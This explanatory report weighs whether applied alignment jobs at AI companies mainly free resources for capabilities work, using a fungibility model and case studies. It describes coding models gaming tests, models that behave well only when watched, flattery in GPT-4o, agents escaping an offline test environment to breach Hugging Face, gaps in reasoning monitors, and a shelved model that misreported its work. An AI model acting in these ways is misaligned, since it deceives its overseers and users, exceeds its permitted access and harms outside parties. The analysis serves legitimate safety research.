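# Does applied alignment work at AI companies mainly free resources for capabilities?

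## Applied alignment work and the people who do it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to large AI models, and they employ researchers and engineers to make those models behave as intended. For example, a customer might give a coding model a faulty program and a set of automated tests, and ask it to keep working until every test passes. The model can repair the fault, but it can also rewrite the tests, or add code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Training that rewards passed tests will reward those tricks as much as the repair. To get rid of the behaviour, researchers collect examples of it, build a check that catches it, change what the training rewards and train the model again. They then have to find out whether the model has stopped cheating or has only learned to cheat in ways the check does not detect.

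Stopping a model from gaming tests gives the customer software that works, and it also strengthens the company's safety case, which is its argument and evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Much of that evidence comes from tests, and it is weaker if the model games them. Calibration is a similar task. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, a job posting for its alignment team, includes the duty "Train model to be calibrated on correctness and risk". When a well-calibrated model gives an answer with 90 per cent confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. A hospital or a law firm would pay for that, and anyone deciding how far to trust a more powerful model needs it too.

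This kind of work is profitable, so some people argue that the companies would do it anyway, and that a researcher who takes the job out of concern about catastrophe mainly frees staff and money for making models more powerful. The argument depends on distinguishing between kinds of work, and that distinction is easier to define than to apply.

Applied alignment work aims to make a company's current or next commercial models follow instructions, tell the truth and avoid harm. Long-range alignment work is research on aligning future systems that people can no longer reliably check. Capabilities work aims to make models do more, or work faster or more cheaply. These definitions classify work by its aim, but alignment work can also improve capabilities. For example, training a coding model to stop faking its tests also makes it a better coding model.

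### How a company trains a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and some skill at reasoning. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what a user asks. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

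Post-training is everything the company does to the model after its initial training. Engineers train it on examples of good answers, or give it problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics or code with tests, and reward success. Most applied alignment work happens during post-training, and so does a good deal of capabilities work, with the same tools and often on the same model.

One of those tools is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In the usual version, people compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to predict how a person would score a new answer. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the main model more likely to produce answers like those that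 scored well.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described RLHF as the company's main technique for aligning the language models it then sold. OpenAI had used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a class of models built from pretrained ones such as GPT-3. People preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger, although the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3 and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Customers on average preferred InstructGPT too, though some found it less creative. It still failed to follow some simple instructions and sometimes gave untrue or toxic answers.

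RLHF also works only as far as people can judge the answers, a limit OpenAI acknowledged at the time. A rater can tell whether a short reply is polite and mostly right, but may not find every flaw in a large body of code or a scientific paper. A model trained on that rater's approval may then learn to write what looks right. Long-range alignment work addresses this problem. In one early experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50 per cent more flaws on average.

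### Where the companies draw the line

Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that the company had teams for "practical alignment" and others for "scalable alignment". The practical alignment teams tried to make the models in use as aligned as possible, while the scalable alignment teams looked for methods that would still work on models "beyond human supervision". Practical alignment is close to what this report calls applied alignment work, and scalable alignment is close to long-range work. Hilton added that the teams worked closely with one another.

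Research with no product in view was better protected from commercial pressure in those days. Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, later described himself as "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side in an interview for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. He thought staying insulated would probably be harder now.

Google DeepMind's main group for long-range work avoided product work for longer. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that their team used to avoid whatever was a current priority for Gemini, Google's commercial model, because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. A newer part of the team, called Deep Alignment, now looks for projects likely to carry over to future systems and then works with the Gemini teams to put them into production. One reason they give for the change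 is that today's models probably resemble the ones that will substantially speed up AI research. By the definitions used here, this is applied alignment work that people chose for long-range reasons. The team still does research specifically for systems people cannot check, including work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the flaw.

OpenAI's job postings combine the two kinds of work in one role. The *Technical Lead, Safety Research* role, advertised in June 2026 with a salary of $460,000 to $555,000, includes exploratory research on detecting misalignment and on human oversight of long-running tasks. The person hired would also "Implement new methods in OpenAI's core model training" and launch safety improvements in the company's products. The role is part of producing the model OpenAI sells, with some room for longer-term research.

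Applied alignment staff work so close to the main training runs for a practical reason, which Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team, explained to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in June 2026. A company has to produce one set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it must satisfy perhaps a hundred separate constraints. Changing the process to improve safety also changes something else that nobody expected. A researcher who wants a safety method in the final model therefore has to work with the people responsible for the other constraints, many of whom do capabilities work.

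### How many people do it

Hilton wrote in a 2022 post that OpenAI had roughly 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, together about half of the organisation. OpenAI therefore had about three capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher, and alignment researchers were about a tenth of all staff. Hilton was an OpenAI employee at the time, and the executives Sam Altman and Mira Murati reviewed a draft. The figures describe OpenAI only in 2022. In March 2026 he added that many of the post's claims are no longer true of OpenAI, and warned that the company and its leadership have a strong tendency to make misleading statements.

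There is no public figure for the size of OpenAI's alignment team alone. The nearest recent figure comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee. He testified in the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people there work on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026). That total includes the alignment team and the people who build guardrails, assess dangerous capabilities, write the rules for model behaviour and investigate particular problems. Kolter also said that other teams now do some of the research once done by two safety groups that the company dissolved.

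OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), so the 200 came to between 4 and 5 per cent of staff. That share is lower than the tenth of 2022, but the drop doesn't show that OpenAI has turned away from alignment, because a company with a mass-market product employs many people who do no research. OpenAI does not publish its current ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers, which would be better evidence.

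Less is public about Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a chart of who holds power at the company, but no public figure shows how many of them work on alignment. Google DeepMind's safety team gave no headcount in its 2026 posts. In 2024 it had between 30 and 50 members, depending on how the team was defined. That range excluded people working on the safety of products then in use, who are the most important to count for applied alignment work.

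In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) called the investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. According to *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves some 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The tally is rough and does not define a safety role, which could mean alignment research, policy work or the policing of user abuse.

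Any such count will also miss people who do applied alignment work under another job title. When Hilton named the OpenAI teams whose work seemed useful for reducing existential risk, he included the reinforcement learning and human data teams along with the alignment team. Headcount also measures effort less well than it did in 2022, because coding agents now do much of the engineering. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say that applicants may use such agents in every engineering interview and that they expect most who choose not to will fail.

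Nobody has a firm figure for the share of the safety field that works inside AI companies. Transformer describes the research as moving from universities to companies and non-profits. Informal estimates of this share range from about a seventh to more than half. The low estimate comes from counting only people on dedicated research teams, and the high one from giving more weight to the most talented researchers. Even at the low estimate, the companies together would be a major employer in a small field.

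### Why they took the job

For this argument, a safety-motivated researcher is someone who takes the job mainly to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. It is uncertain how many people doing applied alignment work fit that description, and the evidence is mostly impressions.

Hilton's impression in 2022 was that only a minority of OpenAI's staff would give reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) as their top reason for joining, though he said he had no survey data behind this. He thought significantly more would name reducing risk of some kind, or another public-spirited principle in the company's charter. He said existential risk was a substantial motive for a larger proportion of those who joined in safety-focused roles, but did not say how large. Some employees came to care about it only after they joined.

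Google DeepMind's safety team openly selects for concern about existential risk. Farquhar and Shah write that the team's members accept that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, might come soon and might pose existential risks, and that they feel a responsibility to act. Applicants whose past jobs don't show this have to explain why they want to move into the field. OpenAI's two job postings have looser criteria. The technical lead should show "a passion for AI safety" and have at least four years' experience in the field, while the alignment researcher should want to build models that are trustworthy, safe and reliable, as many good engineers do without holding any view about extinction.

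*Gambling with our lives* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who had just left Anthropic said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. This is testimony about belief rather than motive, since someone can believe that and still have joined for the science or the salary. Others will have joined because they believed it and thought the work would go worse without them.

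## The fungibility argument, premise by premise

If a foreign donor pays for hospitals that a government was going to build anyway, the government can spend its own hospital budget on roads or soldiers. The hospitals carry the donor's name, but the donation really added the roads or the soldiers. Economists call aid of this kind fungible. The argument about applied alignment work treats a researcher's labour in the same way, and it has four premises:

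1. The company wants the work for commercial reasons and would get it done without the safety-motivated researcher.
2. Other people can do it about as well.
3. Whatever she frees, whether staff time, money or computing power, goes to capabilities work.
4. The added capabilities work does more harm than her alignment work does good.

Suppose she takes a job stopping a coding model from gaming its tests. Customers complain about the gaming, so the company would have assigned someone to fix it anyway. If she had turned the job down, a good engineer would have moved over from the group that trains the model to write harder programs. Because she accepts, he stays in that group. Customers get the same repaired model either way, but capabilities work has one more engineer than if she had declined.

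One can accept only part of this argument. If the company wants the work and others can do it, then she does little good there and should look for a job where she would matter more. To conclude that she does harm, one must also believe that the freed capacity goes to capabilities and does enough damage there. Evidence about customers and job applicants bears on how much good she does, while the harm depends on how the company uses the people and money it has left over.

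Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, applied a version of the milder conclusion to governments and charitable foundations that fund alignment research. Companies already have strong incentives to make their systems more useful, so public money for alignment work that mainly adds usefulness might only replace corporate spending. They advised funders to favour projects that reduce large-scale risk a lot relative to how much they add to usefulness. They still called alignment efforts extremely valuable and did not think funders should stop supporting them.

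### How a profit-seeking company divides its budget

The clearest recent version of the argument is a model of a company that spends money only to make money. Safety work pays because it protects the brand and prevents harms that would lead to lawsuits or regulation. Capabilities work pays because customers want better models. Each has diminishing returns, since the company deals with the worst faults and the most promising improvements first. If the last dollar spent on safety earns $1.50 and the last dollar spent on capabilities earns $1.20, the company gains by moving money into safety until the two returns are equal.

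When a researcher joins the company and does profitable safety work, she doesn't change what customers, courts or regulators reward, so the company has no reason to want more safety than before. On this model, it cuts back on safety work by everyone else, and her work makes almost no difference.

Hiring a researcher who cares about the cause can also do a small harm if she is unusually good. The company might have had to pay more for an equally good person who did not care about it, and it will probably spend most of the saving on capabilities. An outside researcher who publishes the same kind of work saves the whole cost for every company that uses the results.

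The effect on safety is close to zero but not zero, because a gift makes the company richer and it may spend some of the gain on safety. Suppose the company has $100 million, and its most profitable split is $10 million for safety and $90 million for capabilities. A foundation then supplies $1 million of safety work. The company now has $101 million in resources, and if the same split is still the most profitable, it ends up with $10.1 million of safety work and $90.9 million of capabilities work. The foundation's $1 million has therefore added $100,000 to safety and $900,000 to capabilities.

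An employee paid the market wage gives away nothing comparable. She frees only the difference between her salary and what an equally good replacement would cost, which may be small or zero. If she frees something larger, it is probably the time of the person who would otherwise have done her job, as with the engineer who stayed in his old group.

The example also assumes a fixed budget. A company that can raise as much capital as it wants will already have paid for every capabilities project it expects to be profitable. If it saves $900,000, it has no new project worth funding, so it might borrow less. The better a company is at funding every profitable project, the more replaceable the safety researcher is, but the less reason there is to expect freed money to speed up capabilities. The argument works better for resources a company cannot easily buy more of, such as experienced researchers,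 or computing power during a shortage.

Someone who accepts the fungibility model still has reasons to make exceptions. A researcher who cares about catastrophe may do the job better than commercial pressure requires. Someone who works only to a measurable target might train a model that passes the tests and conceals its faults, and the company might not notice the difference for years. Company leaders may also spend some money on catastrophic risk out of conviction, so part of the money the researcher frees could go to other safety work. Anyone who trusts one company more than its rivals might count saving it money as a benefit. Safety budgets are also small next to what the companies spend on capabilities, which limits the harm from freed money.

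The largest exception is work that greatly reduces catastrophic risk but adds little revenue. In the model, a company equalises commercial returns, and it can do so with far less safety than the public would choose. Guest and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Competition pushes each developer to put its resources where they bring an advantage over the others. Reductions in large-scale risk are also harder to see and measure than usefulness, and so harder to reward. Finally, developers may capture much of the value their systems create while bearing a smaller share of the damage from a catastrophe, although Guest and colleagues had not tried to measure either share.

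The premise that the company would get the work done anyway is most plausible when customers would notice the problem the work fixes. A company loses sales if its coding model games tests, for example, but it could skip a study of how a much stronger model might deceive the people checking it without losing anything for years.

### Harm that comes from the work itself

The fungibility argument gets its name from the claim that alignment work does harm by freeing capacity for capabilities work. That harm depends entirely on what the replacement would have done. Critics of alignment jobs also argue that the work itself makes models more capable or easier to sell as a by-product.

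The method may improve the model, as with the coding model that stops faking its tests. Customers' payments for the better model then help fund the next one, and engineers can use the better model to build it. Alignment research can also produce ideas that capabilities researchers use. Guest and colleagues cite a team that increased the amount of text a model can handle at once and credited interpretability research, which studies what a neural network computes internally, as an inspiration. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidents add up to much, because so many people are already trying to improve capabilities on purpose.

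The work may also remove an obstacle to selling the model. Guest and colleagues call one form of this the "dangerous valley", in which a system becomes safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but not safe enough for the release to be good for society. As an invented example, suppose a release would earn the company $1 billion, while a serious accident would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $95 billion. If the chance of an accident is 30 per cent, the company's expected loss is $1.5 billion and it holds the model back. Alignment work then cuts the chance to 10 per cent. The company's expected loss falls to $500 million, so it releases the model, exposing everyone else to an expected loss of $9.5 billion. The public would benefit overall only if the benefits to customers exceeded that loss.

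Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) relied mostly on harms of this second kind. Ellen argued that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn those models into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. Ellen also argued that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

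When someone asked whether it would really be better for less competent people to hold these jobs, Ellen said she preferred "less talented sketchy-looking people" joining the companies. That preference makes sense only if a talented, well-meaning researcher gives the company something her replacement would not. But the fungibility argument requires that the replacement do the job about as well.

Both critics oppose the same job, but their reasons conflict. A researcher causes a by-product of her work only to the extent that the company would not have got it without her. If another engineer would have made the coding model just as reliable and saleable, she did not cause the extra sales. If nobody else would have, she caused the sales but displaced nobody, and so freed no resources. Both objections can be partly true, but they cannot both apply in full.

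One reader replied to Ellen that turning down such a job leaves it to someone who is, on average, less skilled and less motivated towards safety. The company would still use the job to look responsible, only slightly less effectively, and would employ one fewer person worried about the risk. The reader added that taking a capabilities job at a major company was probably net positive too, since someone else would do that work almost as well without the concern for safety.

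If replaceability cancels most of the good done by taking an alignment job, it should also cancel most of the harm done by taking a capabilities job. People who find that conclusion hard to accept should probably also be less confident about replacement in the alignment case, unless they have evidence that capabilities researchers are harder to replace.

### The dilemma put to Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI before leaving in early 2021, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing in part that other people would have been increasingly likely to adopt the method anyway. A commenter replied that Christiano's work was net neutral if others would have done RLHF for their own reasons, and net negative if they would not have, because of its effect on capabilities.

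Christiano rejected both halves. His reply to the first was, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He said the commenter's reasoning would also imply that scaling up language models made no difference to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, since people would have scaled them for other purposes. He thought most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. His reply to the second was that most things have some harmful effects, and that the size of those effects has to be compared with the size of the good ones.

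His answer to the second half is logically right, since the commenter had shown at most that the work had a downside. The first half needs more care, because developing a method sooner affects both its benefits and its downsides. Suppose a researcher's efforts bring a training method forward from 2028 to 2026. Other researchers get two more years to study how it fails and to start on its successor, and companies get two more years to sell products that use it.

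Christiano said his team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that companies would have developed it themselves once it did. If he is right, the early work gave alignment research extra years with RLHF without bringing the commercial benefits much sooner. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, started a separate dispute over whether he is right.

Defenders of alignment work have to be as consistent as its critics. Another commenter on Christiano's post recalled years of conversations in which people doubted that RLHF would remove a barrier to selling language models, but also argued that the work might well not happen without them. If they were right that it depended on them, they can claim credit for its safety benefits, but they are also responsible for whatever it did for sales.

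### The argument in numbers

A simple model keeps these claims consistent. It compares the world in which the researcher takes the job with the world in which she does not, using the following quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the company would get the work done without her.
- *a* is the safety value of her work, and *a′* is the safety value of the replacement's.
- *k* is the by-product of her work, and *k′* is the by-product of the replacement's.
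- *c* is what the freed capacity would add to capabilities if all of it went there, and *r* is the share that does.

If nobody else would have done the work, which has probability 1 − *p*, she adds the whole of *a*. If someone would have, she adds only the difference between her work and theirs:

Safety gain = (1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(*a* − *a′*)

The by-products follow the same rule, except that when a replacement exists she also frees that replacement's capacity:

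Capabilities gain = (1 − *p*)*k* + *p*[(*k* − *k′*) + *rc*]

Suppose *a* = 10, *a′* = 6, *k* = *k′* = 2, *c* = 5, *r* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8. A replacement would then very likely do her work if she didn't, though noticeably less well, and half of what she frees goes to capabilities. The safety gain is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. The capabilities gain is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (0 + 2.5) = 2.4.

If the company is certain to get the work done, and equally well, then *p* is 1 and *a′* is 10. The safety gain falls to 0 and the capabilities gain is 2.5. The fungibility argument describes this case. The table adds two others.

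| Would the work happen without her? | *p* | *a′* | Safety gain | Capabilities gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | none | 10 | 2 |
| Probably, but less well | 0.8 | 6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Certainly, but less well | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Certainly, and equally well | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show which quantities matter most. If the company would certainly get the work done anyway, the safety gain falls from 10 to 4, and it falls to zero only if the replacement would be equally good. With these figures, a person could accept that the company would always fill the job and still think that she does a fair amount of good in it.

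The capabilities gain rises only slightly, from 2 to 2.5, because her share of the by-product shrinks as the freed capacity grows. When *p* is 0.8, the correct figure is 2.4. Adding the full by-product of 2 to the full effect of freed capacity, 2.5, would give 4.5, nearly twice as much. If her work has large by-products, being replaceable makes her less harmful. For example, if *k* and *k′* were both 4, the capabilities gain would fall from 4 to 2.5 as *p* rose from 0 to 1.

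Christiano's point about timing applies to *a′* and *k′*. A replacement who would do equally good work two years later has a lower *a′* if the delay does harm, and a lower *k′* if the company would have been selling the improvement in the meantime. The harm from a premature release is part of *a*, so *a* can be negative.

The model leaves out at least two things that favour taking the job. It doesn't count the benefit of freed capacity that goes to other alignment work. It also doesn't count the money the company spends on employing her when nobody else would have done the work, some of which might otherwise have gone to capabilities. On the other side, well-behaved products may reduce the number of warning signs that prompt governments to act, and the model leaves this out too.

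### Comparing the two gains

The safety gain of 5.2 and the capabilities gain of 2.4 are in different units, so comparing them requires deciding how many units of safety make up for one unit of capabilities. In the example, the job does net good if that exchange rate is below about 2.2. If the company is certain to fill the job with a less able replacement, the rate has to be below 1.6. If the replacement is equally good, the job does harm at any positive rate, though the harm may be slight.

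One could measure the safety gain as a reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and the capabilities gain as the number of days by which powerful AI arrives earlier. The exchange rate is then the extra risk from each day lost. Someone who thinks the world badly needs more time to prepare will set it high. Christiano set it fairly low, partly because he expected most of the useful safety research to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones. So two people could agree on every fact about hiring and budgets and still disagree about the job.

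A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* objected that nobody can do this weighing honestly. Most of the ways a piece of work might advance alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach any verdict, and they will want to find that their own work is good on balance. The suspicion is reasonable, particularly when the person doing the weighing is already paid by an AI company. But a critic who has already decided that the companies are harmful is just as free to choose the numbers.

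Guest and colleagues recommend that funders consult outside experts, ask projects to explain in detail how they reduce risk, and have others look for flaws in the explanations. This should catch some wishful thinking, but it won't produce an agreed exchange rate between risk reduction and usefulness. When they listed kinds of work that they thought reduced risk a lot relative to usefulness, their own reviewers sometimes disagreed with the examples.

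She also has to compare the job with whatever else she would do. Suppose one unit of capabilities cancels one unit of safety. The job in the first example is then worth 5.2 − 2.4, or 2.8. If she would otherwise write software for a bank, with no effect on either, she does more good at the AI company. If she could instead join a non-profit where her work would add 4 units of safety and 0.5 units of capabilities, that job is worth 3.5 and she should take it, even though the company job does more good than harm. The reader who defended company jobs in reply to Ellen similarly called them highly net positive but added that funding for safety research elsewhere would probably be better still.

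The non-profit's figures also have to account for replacement. If it has forty good applicants for one post, someone nearly as able will probably do the work without her, and most of the non-profit's apparent advantage over the company disappears.

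## Would companies pay for the work anyway?

The first premise, that the company would get the work done without the safety-motivated researcher, is more plausible for some alignment failures than for others. A failure mostly costs a company money when an outsider notices it and cancels a subscription or takes legal action. Outsiders notice some failures within minutes but may never notice others.

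### Who notices the fault

Customers notice ignored instructions most easily. A customer who asks for a summary in French and gets one in English knows at once, and can try a rival's model the same day. Faked test results take a little longer to discover, because the tests pass and the program fails only when somebody runs it on real data. Businesses that give long tasks to AI agents, models that act on their own with tools such as a web browser, have even more reason to care, since nobody at the business checks each step. Few businesses will give an agent access to their accounts if they can't rely on what it tells them, however skilled it is.

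Complaints about harmful content often come from people other than the user. Someone who asks a model for help with fraud is satisfied if he gets it. The complaint comes from the victim, or from a journalist who tries the same request, and the company may then face a lawsuit or an official investigation. It therefore has a reason to spend money on refusals that some of its users don't want.

Almost nobody outside an AI company notices if its model behaves well only when watched. Suppose training has produced a model that cheats when it finds signs that no monitor is running, and otherwise does honest work. The model does well in both the company's tests and customers' own trials. If a rival spent a year removing this fault from its model, the two products would look the same at the time of sale, so the rival could not charge more for the fix.

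A company may fix a fault that drives away customers but leave one that mostly endangers other people, as a rough calculation with made-up figures shows. Suppose each of two faults would cost $5 million to fix. The first, faked tests, would drive away customers worth $40 million a year in profit, so the company fixes it. The second is hidden and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs the company $1 billion. That is an expected loss of $1 million a year, so the fix would take five years to pay for itself, which is a long time in this industry. If the same accident would cost everyone else $100 billion, their expected loss is $100 million a year, or twenty times the price of the fix, but the company decides whether to pay for it.

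The chance that the company would get the work done without her, *p* in the earlier model, is therefore close to 1 for the faked tests and may be close to 0 for the hidden fault.

One objection is that customers would care about hidden faults if they knew of them, because an untrustworthy model might harm them directly. A firm's good environmental record, by contrast, mostly benefits strangers. Customers wouldn't need to check the model themselves, just as most people rely on inspectors to judge whether a bridge is sound. This is a reasonable hope, and public accidents make it more likely to come true. But inspectors would need a reliable test, and a model that behaves well only when watched will tend to pass.

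Companies also might not pay to fully fix the faults customers can see, since a customer can notice a fault and keep paying. Many people would choose a brilliant model that occasionally lies about its work over an honest one that can't do the job. The company will then reduce the lying until further improvement stops bringing in sales. A researcher who only helps it reach that point is replaceable, but one who gets it to go further adds something customers wouldn't have paid for.

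### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers instead of improving them.

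Customers had helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and went with the users. It completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the old version.

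The speed of the reversal supports the first premise. OpenAI also promised to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics look good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It is hard to believe that a company with so many users would have left the flattery in place if it had had one fewer safety-motivated employee.

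But the commercial signal favored flattery at first. Users rate an answer just after reading it, while the harm from flattery comes later, perhaps after someone has quit his job because the model encouraged him to. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would change how it uses feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with bad advice that users come to regret, but it will do less for someone who is content to rely on a flattering model for years.

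OpenAI already had people studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the model, but it had not made their work part of its release checks. If a researcher had turned that work into a sycophancy test a month earlier, she would probably have spared users those few days of the flattering model. The company began adding such a test after the rollback anyway, so she would have contributed by getting it done before the damage. The value of having a test earlier depends on the fault. For flattery, it would have prevented a few days' exposure, though across an enormous number of people. For a fault that can cause a catastrophe, the first few days might matter more than anything afterwards.

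### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious failure occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was internally testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test environment was meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as well as part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

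The agents were largely looking for answers to their test. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by completing a task in a way nobody intended. A coding model that fakes its test results has the same fault. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fix it and says it had invested significantly in doing so. The agents also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. During one of the training runs that produced the experimental model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common, and the training had then reinforced them.

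OpenAI protected its customers with instructions, automatic reviewers and filters that it had not applied to these internal tests. It later found that the ChatGPT set-up could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

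Some of the safeguards were missing for a legitimate reason, since a company has to remove some of them to find out the worst a model can do. But a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning need not interfere with that measurement. Monitoring was missing where one would expect if commercial incentives decided which protections to build first, although a single incident can't show that they did. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that some of OpenAI's internal training runs had also gone unmonitored.

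Customers did not raise the alarm either. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. A team inside OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp how significant this was. So even when a company's staff notice a hidden fault, someone also has to persuade its leaders that the fault matters.

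Most of the detail comes from OpenAI. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI spent heavily on the problems the incident had exposed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on August 28. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

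OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, uses tools in training or testing. It is adding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and for distrusting instructions from other agents without the authority to give them. For GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models.

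OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* took the pause as evidence that OpenAI was not playing up the incident as marketing, since stopping training disrupts the product cycle and reduces profits. The post added that this would be wrong if OpenAI had needed to rearrange its computing hardware anyway. The pause lasted only two weeks, and outsiders can't put a figure on its cost.

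These changes make the first premise more plausible for some kinds of work than it was before the incident. In June 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring every internal test, so a researcher who wanted to do that would have been proposing something new. By September it was company policy, and if she had left, someone else would have had to do it. People who want to do work the company would not otherwise do therefore have to look for failures that have not yet caused public embarrassment.

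Another company may not respond to the same warning sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make them more or less willing to pause, because investors dislike both accidents and delays.

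Competition also limits what a company will do alone. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, read the letter as describing a coordination problem. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says each company expects that stopping alone would harm it greatly and achieve little, because its competitors would carry on. If he is right, companies will spend less on caution than many of their own employees want.

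### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment problems. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less consistent than its predecessor in telling users honestly what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

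This is better evidence for the premise than the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI acted before the release and gave up a more capable product. It mainly lost time, since it said it would work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

Still, customers would have noticed both faults. A business that lets an agent work on its files will eventually find out that the agent reported a backup it never made. After a summer of news about misbehaving agents, OpenAI also had its reputation to protect. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do about a fault that customers could not see. Its tests caught this dishonesty because the model was dishonest during them. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well in them might have gone on sale in October.

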